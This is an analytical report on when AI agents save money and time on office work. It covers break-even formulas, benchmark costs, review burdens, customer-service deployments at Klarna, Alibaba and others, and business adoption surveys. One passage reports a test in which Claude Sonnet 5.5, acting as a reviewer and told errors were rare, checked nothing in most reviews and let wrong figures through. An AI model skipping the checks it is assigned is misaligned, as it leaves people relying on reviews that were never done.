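An agent is cheaper than a person if it succeeds often enough to cover the cost of running it and checking its work. At a wage of $40 an hour, the leading models of mid-2026 were too expensive for the long office tasks in OSWorld 2.0. At least one cheaper agent now saves a little money on those tasks, according to its maker's figures. An agent can also finish a run sooner than a skilled person would finish the task, but each failed run delays the work.

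### The break-even success rate

Suppose an employer gives an agent every task of a certain kind. Someone checks each result, and a person redoes the failed tasks from scratch. Let *a* be the cost of an agent run, *r* the cost of the review, *h* the cost of a person doing the task, and *p* the share of tasks the agent completes. The average cost per task is:

cost of delegating = a + r + (1 − p)h

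This is less than h when:

p > (a + r) ÷ h

If running an agent and reviewing its work costs a quarter as much as having a person do the task, the agent has to complete more than a quarter of its tasks to save money. If it costs more than having a person do the task, delegating cannot save money even if the agent completes every task.

### Long office tasks at $40 an hour

The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, which costs $64 at $40 an hour. The review cost in the table is $6.67, based on an assumed ten minutes at the same rate. The costs per run come from *OSWORLD 2.0* and, for Sai, from Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026).

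| Agent | Cost of a run | Strict completion needed | Strict completion achieved | Average cost of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | Over 100% | 20.6% | $130 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 63% | 18.2% | $93 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 50% | 13.0% | $88 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 14% | 4.6% | $70 |
| Sai (August) | $15.70 | 35% | 28.3% | $68 |
| Sai (October) | $14.34 | 33% | 41.7% | $58 |

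Opus 4.8's average run cost more than the person. MiniMax M3 was very cheap but completed too few tasks to cover the cost of reviewing its work. Sai went from a loss of about $4 per task in August to a saving of about $6 in October. The October result is for OSWorld 2.1, a newer release, and Simular does not make clear whether the 41.7% result includes repeated attempts. If it does, the true cost per task is higher.

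Simular also quotes $23.70 per task for Claude Opus 5 and $26.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To break even, they would need to complete 47% and 52% of the tasks respectively, more than either achieved in the results reported earlier.

A stronger model can be worse value for money. Each additional percentage point of strict completion saves the employer 64 cents per task, which is 1% of $64. Opus 4.8's strict completion rate was 7.6 points higher than GPT-5.5's, but it cost $47 more per run, or about $6 per point.

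An agent is more likely to save money when the person's wage is higher, because the agent's price stays the same. At a wage of $80 an hour, Sai would have needed a success rate of 23% to break even in August, and it achieved more than that. Opus 4.8 would have broken even at a wage of about $440 an hour.

Agents can also cost more to run and still save money on expensive projects. Projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $633 on average. If an agent spent $150 on each project, the limit for Claude Fable 5 in July, and a person spent an hour reviewing the result, the agent would need to succeed on 30% of projects to break even. Fable 5's success rate was about half that, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for the newer model. At the same cost, Fable 5.2 might save money overall. It would still be a poor choice for projects at the median cost of $200, which would require a 95% success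 rate.

### Where the calculation is too simple

The OSWorld 2.0 calculation compares a median human time with an average agent cost, but a few very long tasks can raise the average human time well above the median. The midpoints of the five time groups in the earlier table give an average of about 1.9 hours, or $76. At that average, Sai would have needed about 29% in August, still slightly more than it achieved.

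The formula also assumes that each success saves as much human time as the average task takes. In XLANG Lab's tests, agents mostly completed the shorter tasks, so their successes saved less time on average. The formula also leaves out some of the employer's costs, such as writing the request and setting up the agent's access to company software.

The assumption that partial work is worthless probably matters more. Sai's partial score in August was 73.0%. If that meant a person had only 27% of the work left on average, delegating would have cost about $40 per task instead of $68. This is optimistic, because the person has to find out what is missing and may need to undo some of the agent's work. The true cost probably lies between $40 and $68, so using Sai in August could have led to anything from a large saving to a small loss.

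### How much time review takes

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to its 220 public office tasks. On average, an expert's work took 404 minutes per task and cost $361. Grading a deliverable for the first time took 109 minutes and cost $86. The paper used each model's win rate against the experts as the model's chance of success. In the table, a figure above 1 means working with the model is faster than working without it.

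| Model | Win rate | Without review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 appeared 90 times faster than an expert when nobody checked its work, but only 12% faster when the comparison included the time to review one attempt and redo failed work. It also appeared 474 times cheaper unchecked, but including review and redoing reduced that to 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts. GPT-4o made the work slower because it failed so often that review took more time than its successes saved.

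These estimates are probably too pessimistic about failed drafts. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's and most often judged them usable but weaker, so many would not need redoing from scratch. But the experts rated roughly 3% of the failures as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis, and the estimates leave out the harm such mistakes could do.

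Review time limits how much better models can speed up work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that an expert would work at most 3.6 times faster even if every GPT-5 draft were acceptable, because review alone takes 27% as long as doing the task. If GPT-5.5's drafts took as long to produce and check as GPT-5's, the same calculation would give a speedup of about 2.3 times, based on GPT-5.5's 84.9% rate of wins and ties.

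Ten minutes may therefore be too little time to review an OSWorld 2.0 task. If review also took 27% of the time a person needs to do the task, it would last 26 minutes and cost about $17. Sai would then have to complete 49% of the tasks to break even, and with its October results, using it would no longer save money. Review could be quicker for a form with a few fields and slower for a report whose figures come from many files.

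No one seems to have published measurements of how long people spend checking the work of late-2026 agents. The closest evidence comes from Lijo's reanalysis of METR's study of software developers using early-2025 tools. After a colleague had reviewed the code, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing it when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and these times exclude the colleague's review.

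### Errors that the reviewer misses

The basic formula assumes that review catches every failure. If it catches only a share *s*, and each missed failure later costs *c*, the average cost becomes:

cost of delegating = a + r + (1 − p)[s × h + (1 − s) × c]

Suppose, with Sai's October results and ten minutes of review, that the reviewer misses one in ten failures and each missed failure costs $400, or ten hours of work, to fix. The average cost rises from $58 to $78, turning a $6 saving into a $14 loss. The saving disappears once a missed failure costs more than about $160.

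People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison counts only the errors that using the agent adds. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the additional errors per task to get the most time each additional error can take before the tool stops saving time overall. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but adds three errors per hundred tasks, it saves time as long as each additional error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

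In an older experiment that Lijo reanalyses, consultants worked on a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in using it finished in 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 minutes for those without AI. But only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

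An employer could save the cost of review by not checking at all, but this makes sense only when errors are very rare. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below:

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it)

If checking a piece of work takes five minutes, repairing an error takes ten and dealing with a missed error takes 600, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of pieces contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below this threshold, someone would have to check 352 pieces of its work and find no errors. Agents that fail more than half of their tasks are far above this rate.

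Having an AI model do the review can also save human time. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. The test assigned a number of minutes to each lookup and each missed error. When 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure and the model was told this, it caught them all. When it was instead told that only 3% did, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. By the test's time values, the model saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later work. This was a small test of one model, but it suggests that an employer should measure an agent's error rate before relying on an automatic reviewer.

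### What makes a run expensive

Developers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. The table shows prices per million tokens in late 2026. They come from the companies' own pages, except for some Gemini details, which come from Willison.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
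| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Navigator n2 | $0.50 | $0.05 | $4.00 |

Prices have moved in both directions. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, the model before Fable 5.2. Google scheduled the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon to double on 1 December to $4 and $20, the prices Google Cloud lists.

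Most of the cost of a long run probably comes from input, because the scaffold usually resends much of the earlier history, including screenshots, at each step. Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens per OSWorld 2.0 task, which would account for only about $11 of the $72 even at GPT-6 Astra's output price.

Developers charge much less for cached input, which is text that the system has recently processed and can reuse, so Simular keeps the beginning of Sai's prompt unchanged for as long as possible. Sai also summarises its history, sends some steps to smaller specialist models, and writes code that carries out many actions at once. According to Simular, Sai can save its solution to a task as code and run it again, so repeating a task, such as processing an invoice, costs less than doing it the first time.

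A small model can reduce the cost much further. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) reports a partial score of 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0 at $1.46 per task. With ten minutes of review, n2 would need to complete only 13% of the tasks to break even. Yutori gives no strict completion rate, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3% with a slightly lower partial score, so n2 probably completes more than 13%. If review took 26 minutes, n2 would need to complete about 29%, and it is uncertain whether it would. Lowering the cost of a run further would save little, because review already costs several times as much.

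### How long a run takes

OpenAI simulated response times on the offline subset of OSWorld 2.0 and estimated that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task in the full set takes a skilled person about 96 minutes, so both models are probably faster than a person when they succeed.

Failures can cancel an agent's speed advantage. Suppose an agent takes 40 minutes, review takes ten, and a person then redoes any failed task in 96 minutes. If the agent completes 42% of the tasks, the average result arrives after about 106 minutes, ten minutes later than if the person had done the task alone. But the person spends an average of only 66 minutes on each task and can do other work while the agent runs. Delegation is therefore more useful for work that can run overnight than for work a customer is waiting for.

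Early agents were much slower than people. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) describe one that took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which a typical user could do in under 30 seconds. To find out where the time went, they ran Agent S2, with GPT-4.1 as its main model, on 37 tasks from the first OSWorld. Planning the next action and reflecting on the last one took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took a few per cent.

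Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model had to process a growing history of the task. Agents also took unnecessary steps. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out an efficient sequence of actions for each of the 369 tasks and compared these with the records of 16 agents. Even the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Fewer or quicker calls to the model could save a lot of time, but faster mouse actions would have saved little.

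Sending several actions at once reduces the number of calls. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* tests, this cut Opus 4.8's average steps per task from 190.5 to 103. The cost fell only from about $76 to $72, so an agent can become faster without becoming much cheaper.

Customers can also pay double to run OpenAI's Astra up to twice as fast or Anthropic's Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast. Halving a 40-minute run saves 20 minutes, which is worth about $13 if an employee paid $40 an hour would otherwise be waiting. If the employee has other work to do, the extra speed may be worth nothing.

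## What happened when companies put agents in customer service?

AI that advises human support staff has made them more productive, especially beginners. AI that deals with customers directly has taken over many simple contacts, but Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia both cut back on human staff and later partly or fully reversed those cuts. The evidence on advising staff comes mainly from controlled studies, while the evidence on replacing them comes mostly from companies' own announcements, with a large experiment at Alibaba as the main exception.

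### AI that advises a person

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software. An AI tool built on GPT-3 followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool to different workers at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who did not yet have it. This method gives weaker evidence than random assignment, but stronger evidence than comparing companies that chose to adopt AI with companies that did not.

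Workers with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. They spent less time on each chat, and the share of chats they resolved rose slightly. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved most, resolving 30% more issues per hour. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little.

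The tool seems to have spread the habits of the best workers. Beginners' messages came to resemble those of their more skilled colleagues, and workers who had used the tool stayed more productive than before even during outages. Customers also became more polite, and fewer new workers quit.

If the number of issues stayed the same, a 15% productivity gain would let the company do the work in about 13% fewer hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on whether it hired fewer people as a result. The early system they studied could only suggest text, while current agents can look up an order and issue a refund.

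*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, randomized experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. It covered workers who handle returns, refunds and similar problems by chat on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. Some of them received an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Workers with the assistant finished chats sooner and got higher customer ratings, but their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

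As in the American study, weaker workers gained most. Workers whose earlier ratings were in the top fifth got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers contacted the company again. These workers used and trusted the assistant less than others did, so relying on it too much is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted the way they handled several chats at once, because when they used it they spent more time away from each customer and replied more slowly.

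AI suggestions also seem to help less when a worker has to make up for an earlier service failure. Zhang and Narayandas (2026) found that suggested replies improved response speed and customers' mood in some chats, but worked poorly in this situation.

### An AI that handles the chat itself

Alibaba also tested an agent that talks to customers and carries out the service task, with a person supervising. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which ran for 17 days in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves.

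The agent received only standardised problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. The supervising workers handled everything else as before. An algorithm monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker when a request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over on their own initiative.

On the standardised problems, chats were 16.8% shorter with the agent than without it. Customers were about as likely as before to return with the same issue within seven days, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

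To find out why, Wang and colleagues divided the agent's 11,069 chats by how they ended and matched each one with a similar chat that a person had handled throughout. The table shows the differences.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| The algorithm called a person for a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
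| The algorithm called a person for a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

All the time saved came from the chats that the agent finished alone. The other 65% took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. The chats the agent finished alone also seem to account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in satisfaction. This estimate weights each group's drop by its share of chats and assumes that customers in every group were equally likely to leave a rating.

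Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in these chats to the agent's communication style, because repeat contacts did not rise. That is plausible, but customers may not have contacted the company again because they gave up, rather than because their problem was solved. The comparison between groups is also less secure than the overall result. Alibaba randomly assigned workers but not how chats ended, and matching can miss differences between customers.

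Workers were worst at rescuing chats when the customer was already frustrated. After taking over these chats, they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, and made less effort to find out what was wrong or to offer a solution. They showed about as much empathy as in other chats. The algorithm usually detected frustration late, and Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little chance of saving the chat by then. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and got better results.

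Workers who supervised the agent had more time for the chats they handled without it. Those chats became 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher. Across all chats, service was 3.2% faster, with no detectable change in ratings or repeat contacts. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers when the experiment ended.

The agent is more than two years old. The best models now solve about nine in ten simulated retail cases, so a current system would probably need to ask for help less often. The simulations do not measure whether real customers would rate it higher.

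### How to read a resolution rate

Companies usually report a service agent's success as a resolution rate, here meaning the share of the contacts it handled that they count as settled. The rate depends heavily on how they define "settled". Suppose 100 customers ask an agent about a late refund. Forty confirm that they have their answer, 25 close the chat without saying whether they do, and 35 ask for a person. The rate is 40% if the company requires confirmation, but 65% if it counts silence as settled. Some of the silent customers may have what they need, while others may have given up or phoned instead. If the company doesn't link phone calls to earlier chats, the rate stays at 65% however many of them call.

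The more generous definition of a resolution is common in the industry. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin and charges for each resolution, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms the answer or leaves without asking for more help.

A low escalation rate can mean that the agent is good or that customers have trouble getting past it to a person. In its results for the quarter that ended in January 2025, Salesforce said that the agent on its own help site had handled 380,000 conversations and resolved 84% of them, and that only 2% had needed a person. The agent neither resolved nor passed on the other 14%, or about 53,000 conversations.

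At Alibaba, 35% of the agent's chats ended without an escalation, and a company could report all of these as resolved. But across all chats on the platform, customers returned with the same issue within seven days 43% of the time. If the agent's unescalated chats had the same return rate, about 20% of all its chats would have had neither an escalation nor a return.

The agent finished 35% of the suitable chats alone, but only 5.8% of the chats in the experiment were suitable, so it handled about 2% of the total workload by itself. Another company could report the same 35% for an agent that receives every contact, which would save far more labour.

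CX Foundation (2026) warns that service suffers when companies turn cost measures such as containment (keeping customers with the AI) into targets. A manager who has to raise containment can improve the agent or make the button for reaching a person harder to find.

Satisfaction scores are a useful check, but they have limits. Customers rated only 17% of the chats in Alibaba's data. Agents also usually get easier questions than staff do, so equal average scores could hide a worse experience with the agent on the same question. Alibaba's experiment avoided this problem by comparing similar chats, and found lower ratings.

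### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the most famous claim about replacing support staff. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant powered by OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats (reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and matched human staff on customer satisfaction. The company also reported that repeat inquiries fell by 25% and that customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before.

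Klarna has since raised its estimate of the work the assistant does. The figures in the table are all the company's own.

| Date of the claim | Equivalent full-time staff | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 | $40 million expected in 2024 |
| March 2025 (stock market filing) | More than 800 | $39 million in 2024 |
| November 2025 | 853 | $60 million (period not stated) |

The equivalents are estimates, not counts of people who left. They also have no obvious relation to the assistant's workload. OODA Loop reported that in August 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. That is about 1,600 errands per person, whereas the original claim implied about 3,300 conversations per person. An errand may take several conversations, or Klarna may have changed how it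 calculates the equivalents.

The Information called the $39 million saving in Klarna's filing "pitifully small" next to the company's publicity about AI. Fintech Takes points out that, in the same filing, Klarna's customer service and operations costs were falling before the assistant launched. They fell by $47 million in 2023, from $287 million to $240 million, and by $37 million in 2024, to $203 million. Something else was reducing costs in 2023, so the assistant may not be responsible for all of the 2024 fall.

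These costs then rose again, to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025 from $42 million a year earlier, according to CX Dive (2025). Klarna could still have saved the $60 million it claims, because it also had 32% more active users, and cost per user fell by about 10%. But the claimed saving is the difference between actual spending and Klarna's estimate of what it would have spent on people, and outsiders cannot check that estimate.

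In May 2025, Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, and Siemiatkowski said that customers should always be able to speak to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not deal with complicated questions. She said Klarna had also lost experienced staff who knew the company well.

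Klarna disputed the complaints, saying that satisfaction had not dropped. A spokesperson told CX Dive that month that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. All three figures match the first-month results (a fall from 11 minutes to two is 82%), so they may be poor evidence of how the assistant was performing more than a year later.

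Siemiatkowski also rejected the idea that Klarna had given up on AI. That summer he said the company was hiring people for more demanding conversations, which it had previously outsourced, while giving the assistant more work. The assistant had also improved since its early days, when it could not tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services.

On a podcast in February 2026, he admitted that there had been "too much focus on cost", according to CX Dive. Klarna now recruits some of its own customers to answer questions when they have time, much as Uber recruits drivers, and he said satisfaction with them was "through the roof". He expects AI to become the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact to become a "VIP experience", but he also said that Klarna should offer a person to everyone who wants one.

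Siemiatkowski also said that nobody had lost a job because of the assistant. By his account, Klarna had stopped using outsourced staff, who were employed by service companies and moved on to other clients. CX Dive had reported in November that Klarna laid off workers in 2024. Even by Siemiatkowski's account, the outsourced staff lost their work for Klarna, and he gave no figures on what happened to them.

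Klarna has kept this mixture since. In July, *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap* (Wilson, 2026) described it as AI for frequent, repetitive questions and people for complex or sensitive ones. Klarna still plans to shrink. It has gone from 7,000 employees to 3,000, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. He told the same podcast that he foresees no layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year (Fortune, 2026). Those numbers cover the whole company, so we cannot tell from them how many support jobs the assistant has replaced.

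### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Salesforce reported a larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000. The company then explained that it was handling fewer support cases, had stopped filling many of the support jobs that became vacant, and had moved hundreds of employees into other areas, such as sales and professional services. The reduction of about 4,000 therefore includes unfilled vacancies and transfers, so it can't be read as the number of people dismissed.

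Salesforce sells the agents it was using, so it has an interest in making them look effective. Its announcement also doesn't include the data that would show whether customers were better or worse off, such as how often they returned with the same problem. Still, Salesforce shrank its support team by 44% and kept serving its customers, which is evidence that agents can take over much of the work, at least where many questions concern one company's software and the answers are in its help pages.

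Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried a much smaller cut and had to withdraw it within weeks. In July 2025, the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. It said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

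In August, the bank apologised and said that the jobs were not redundant. It admitted that its original assessment had not properly considered everything relevant to the business. The affected workers could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

The voice system may well have answered the calls the bank claimed, but that number did not measure how much work was left for staff, including helping callers the system had failed to help. The bank needed to know this before cutting jobs, because a fall of 2,000 calls in one category does not free any staff if other calls increase by more.

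### A right to reach a person

Some laws now limit how companies can use AI to deal with customers. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers ask for a person when the seller uses a chatbot or similar online tool. The right applies before the customer signs a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The EU's general data protection law also lets people ask for human intervention when a company makes a significant decision about them, such as refusing credit, entirely by automated means.

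Spain went further in December 2025 with a law that lets customers of large companies and providers of basic services, such as energy and telecoms, ask to speak to a person instead of a machine. The law gave companies a year to adapt, so there is little evidence yet of its effects.

The value of such a right depends on how quickly the customer can reach a person and what that person can do. Alibaba's customers reached a person when the algorithm detected their frustration, but by then they had spent much of the conversation with the AI agent. They gave lower ratings and came back to customer service more often than similar customers who had dealt with a person from the start.

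## How much office work do agents do in practice?

Agents still seem to do only a small part of office work. About a fifth of US firms use AI of any kind, and two-thirds of those use it only to help people with tasks rather than to take tasks over. Agents are more common in large companies and especially common at Anthropic, which makes them. These measures are indirect because most surveys and usage data count agents together with ordinary chatbots.

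### What people bring to Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the latest edition, in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition had covered a single week. Anthropic (2026) explained in the January edition that Claude classifies the conversations by answering set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user was working or studying, how much Claude decided for itself, and whether it succeeded.

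If an office manager asks Claude to write to a supplier and then asks for a friendlier version, the index would record a work conversation that produced an email draft. It would count the conversation as automated because the manager handed over the whole task and gave only brief feedback. It would count it as augmentation if she had shared the work, for example by developing the draft with Claude or having Claude check her own. An automated conversation need not involve an agent, since the manager may have pasted the text into her email program and sent it herself.

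In the June data, 20% of work conversations with Claude produced a document or report, 9% an explanation, 7% an email draft, and 6% an analysis or summary. These figures cover both ordinary chat and the agent Cowork, so they don't measure how much of the work an agent did.

Claude Code, which Anthropic analyses separately, better shows how people work with an agent. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations overall, and scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude on the same kinds of task. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

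Better models explain only part of the difference between the two groups, since a gap of 0.26 points remained when both used Claude Sonnet. Anthropic suggests that the product matters more than the model. The users may matter too, because people who choose a programming tool are probably more comfortable handing work to a computer.

People also stay involved in the best-paid work. In conversations that matched the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those that matched the worst-paid third, but users took 1.53 times as many turns.

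### Consumer and business use

Businesses can build Claude into their own systems through its API. Anthropic (2026) found in the March edition that these workflows were far more likely to hand over a whole task. Many of these tasks were in customer service. Sales outreach and trading had each at least doubled their share of API use in three months. Sales outreach included researching potential customers, completing their records and drafting cold emails. In trading, Claude monitored markets and proposed investments.

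Use of the consumer product, Claude.ai, was much more mixed. In February, 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, leaving about 46% for work. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of all conversations, so ordinary office work was a minority of use.

In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77% of companies' API use followed automation patterns, a widely quoted figure for delegation that is now out of date. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, and the main text of the June edition gives no new overall figure. A change in the mix of work could have lowered the share even if companies had not become more cautious. Claude Code had come to make up much of the API traffic, and it splits one programming job into many small calls that the index labels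 as separate tasks.

Anthropic sells the systems it measures. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. The index also misses much business use. It covers only Claude, and only API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so it would not include a bank's use of Claude through another company's cloud.

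### How many firms use agents?

Business surveys cover more than one vendor's customers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 replies to a US Census Bureau survey of employers of every size outside farming. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Among those firms, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. The most common tasks for generative AI were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%), and analysing documents (47%), all of which a chatbot can do.

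Among surveyed US firms that used AI, 66% used it only to assist with tasks. At most about 6% of all US firms were therefore using AI to take over tasks or create new ones. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. About one in ten businesses answered the survey, so the results could be skewed if AI users were more or less willing to reply than other firms.

Other surveys find much more use of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) gives the results of a British government survey, and *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives those of Germany's federal statistics office. *The state of AI in 2026*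 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that asked about agents specifically.

| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US firms that use AI in a business function | 18% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, with firms weighted by employment | 32% |
| Ingham | UK businesses that use AI | 32% (16% a year earlier) |
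| *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* | German firms with at least ten employees that use AI | 37% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents at large organisations that are scaling AI agents | 40% (27% a year earlier) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents at smaller organisations that are scaling AI agents | 22% (unchanged) |

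Much of the spread probably comes from which firms each survey counts. Most firms are very small, and small firms use AI less. Giving large employers more weight raises the American figure from 18% to 32%, and the German survey leaves out the smallest firms.

Only the last two rows are about agents, and they include programming. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 31% of respondents said they were scaling agents for programming. If McKinsey counts these among the 40%, the share scaling agents for other work could be from 9% to 40%. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI. Its survey had 1,719 respondents across 97 countries, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). That is too few to represent the firms in most of those countries.

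A firm that has adopted AI may hardly use it. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey of large companies by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. About half of the companies' agent projects were still trials, and people verified 69% of the agents' decisions.

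### Agents at work in three offices

Anthropic is an extreme case of using agents for office work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees also produced more after they adopted new AI tools.

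These gains are hard to attribute to agents alone. Demand for Claude was growing, which would raise sales per person whatever tools the staff used, and employees may adopt new tools when they have more to do. The six-to-one ratio also measures time, so it includes work that someone later discards.

Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now spend time on what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to show what they are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person.

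Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is a study based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes one company in the study that introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. The cut is strong evidence that the company trusted the agent, but not that the agent was accurate.

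At another company, executives began using AI to write their own database queries, and the company decided it no longer needed junior analysts. This also removed a check on the queries. If a query for last quarter's revenue counts refunded orders, it still returns a plausible total, and an analyst who knows the data is more likely to notice the error than an executive who sees only the answer.

Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the 58 companies for variety and that all of them are its customers. The examples show what is possible at companies willing to buy and keep using agents, but they can't be used to estimate how common such results are.

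### How agents differ from scripted automation

Companies automated office work long before they had language models. In robotic process automation (RPA), a developer records or writes a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes, and a program repeats it. A script might open each invoice from a supplier, copy the number, date and amount from known positions, and enter them in the accounts system. It uses the screen much as a person would, but because it follows fixed rules, it cannot interpret an unfamiliar invoice.

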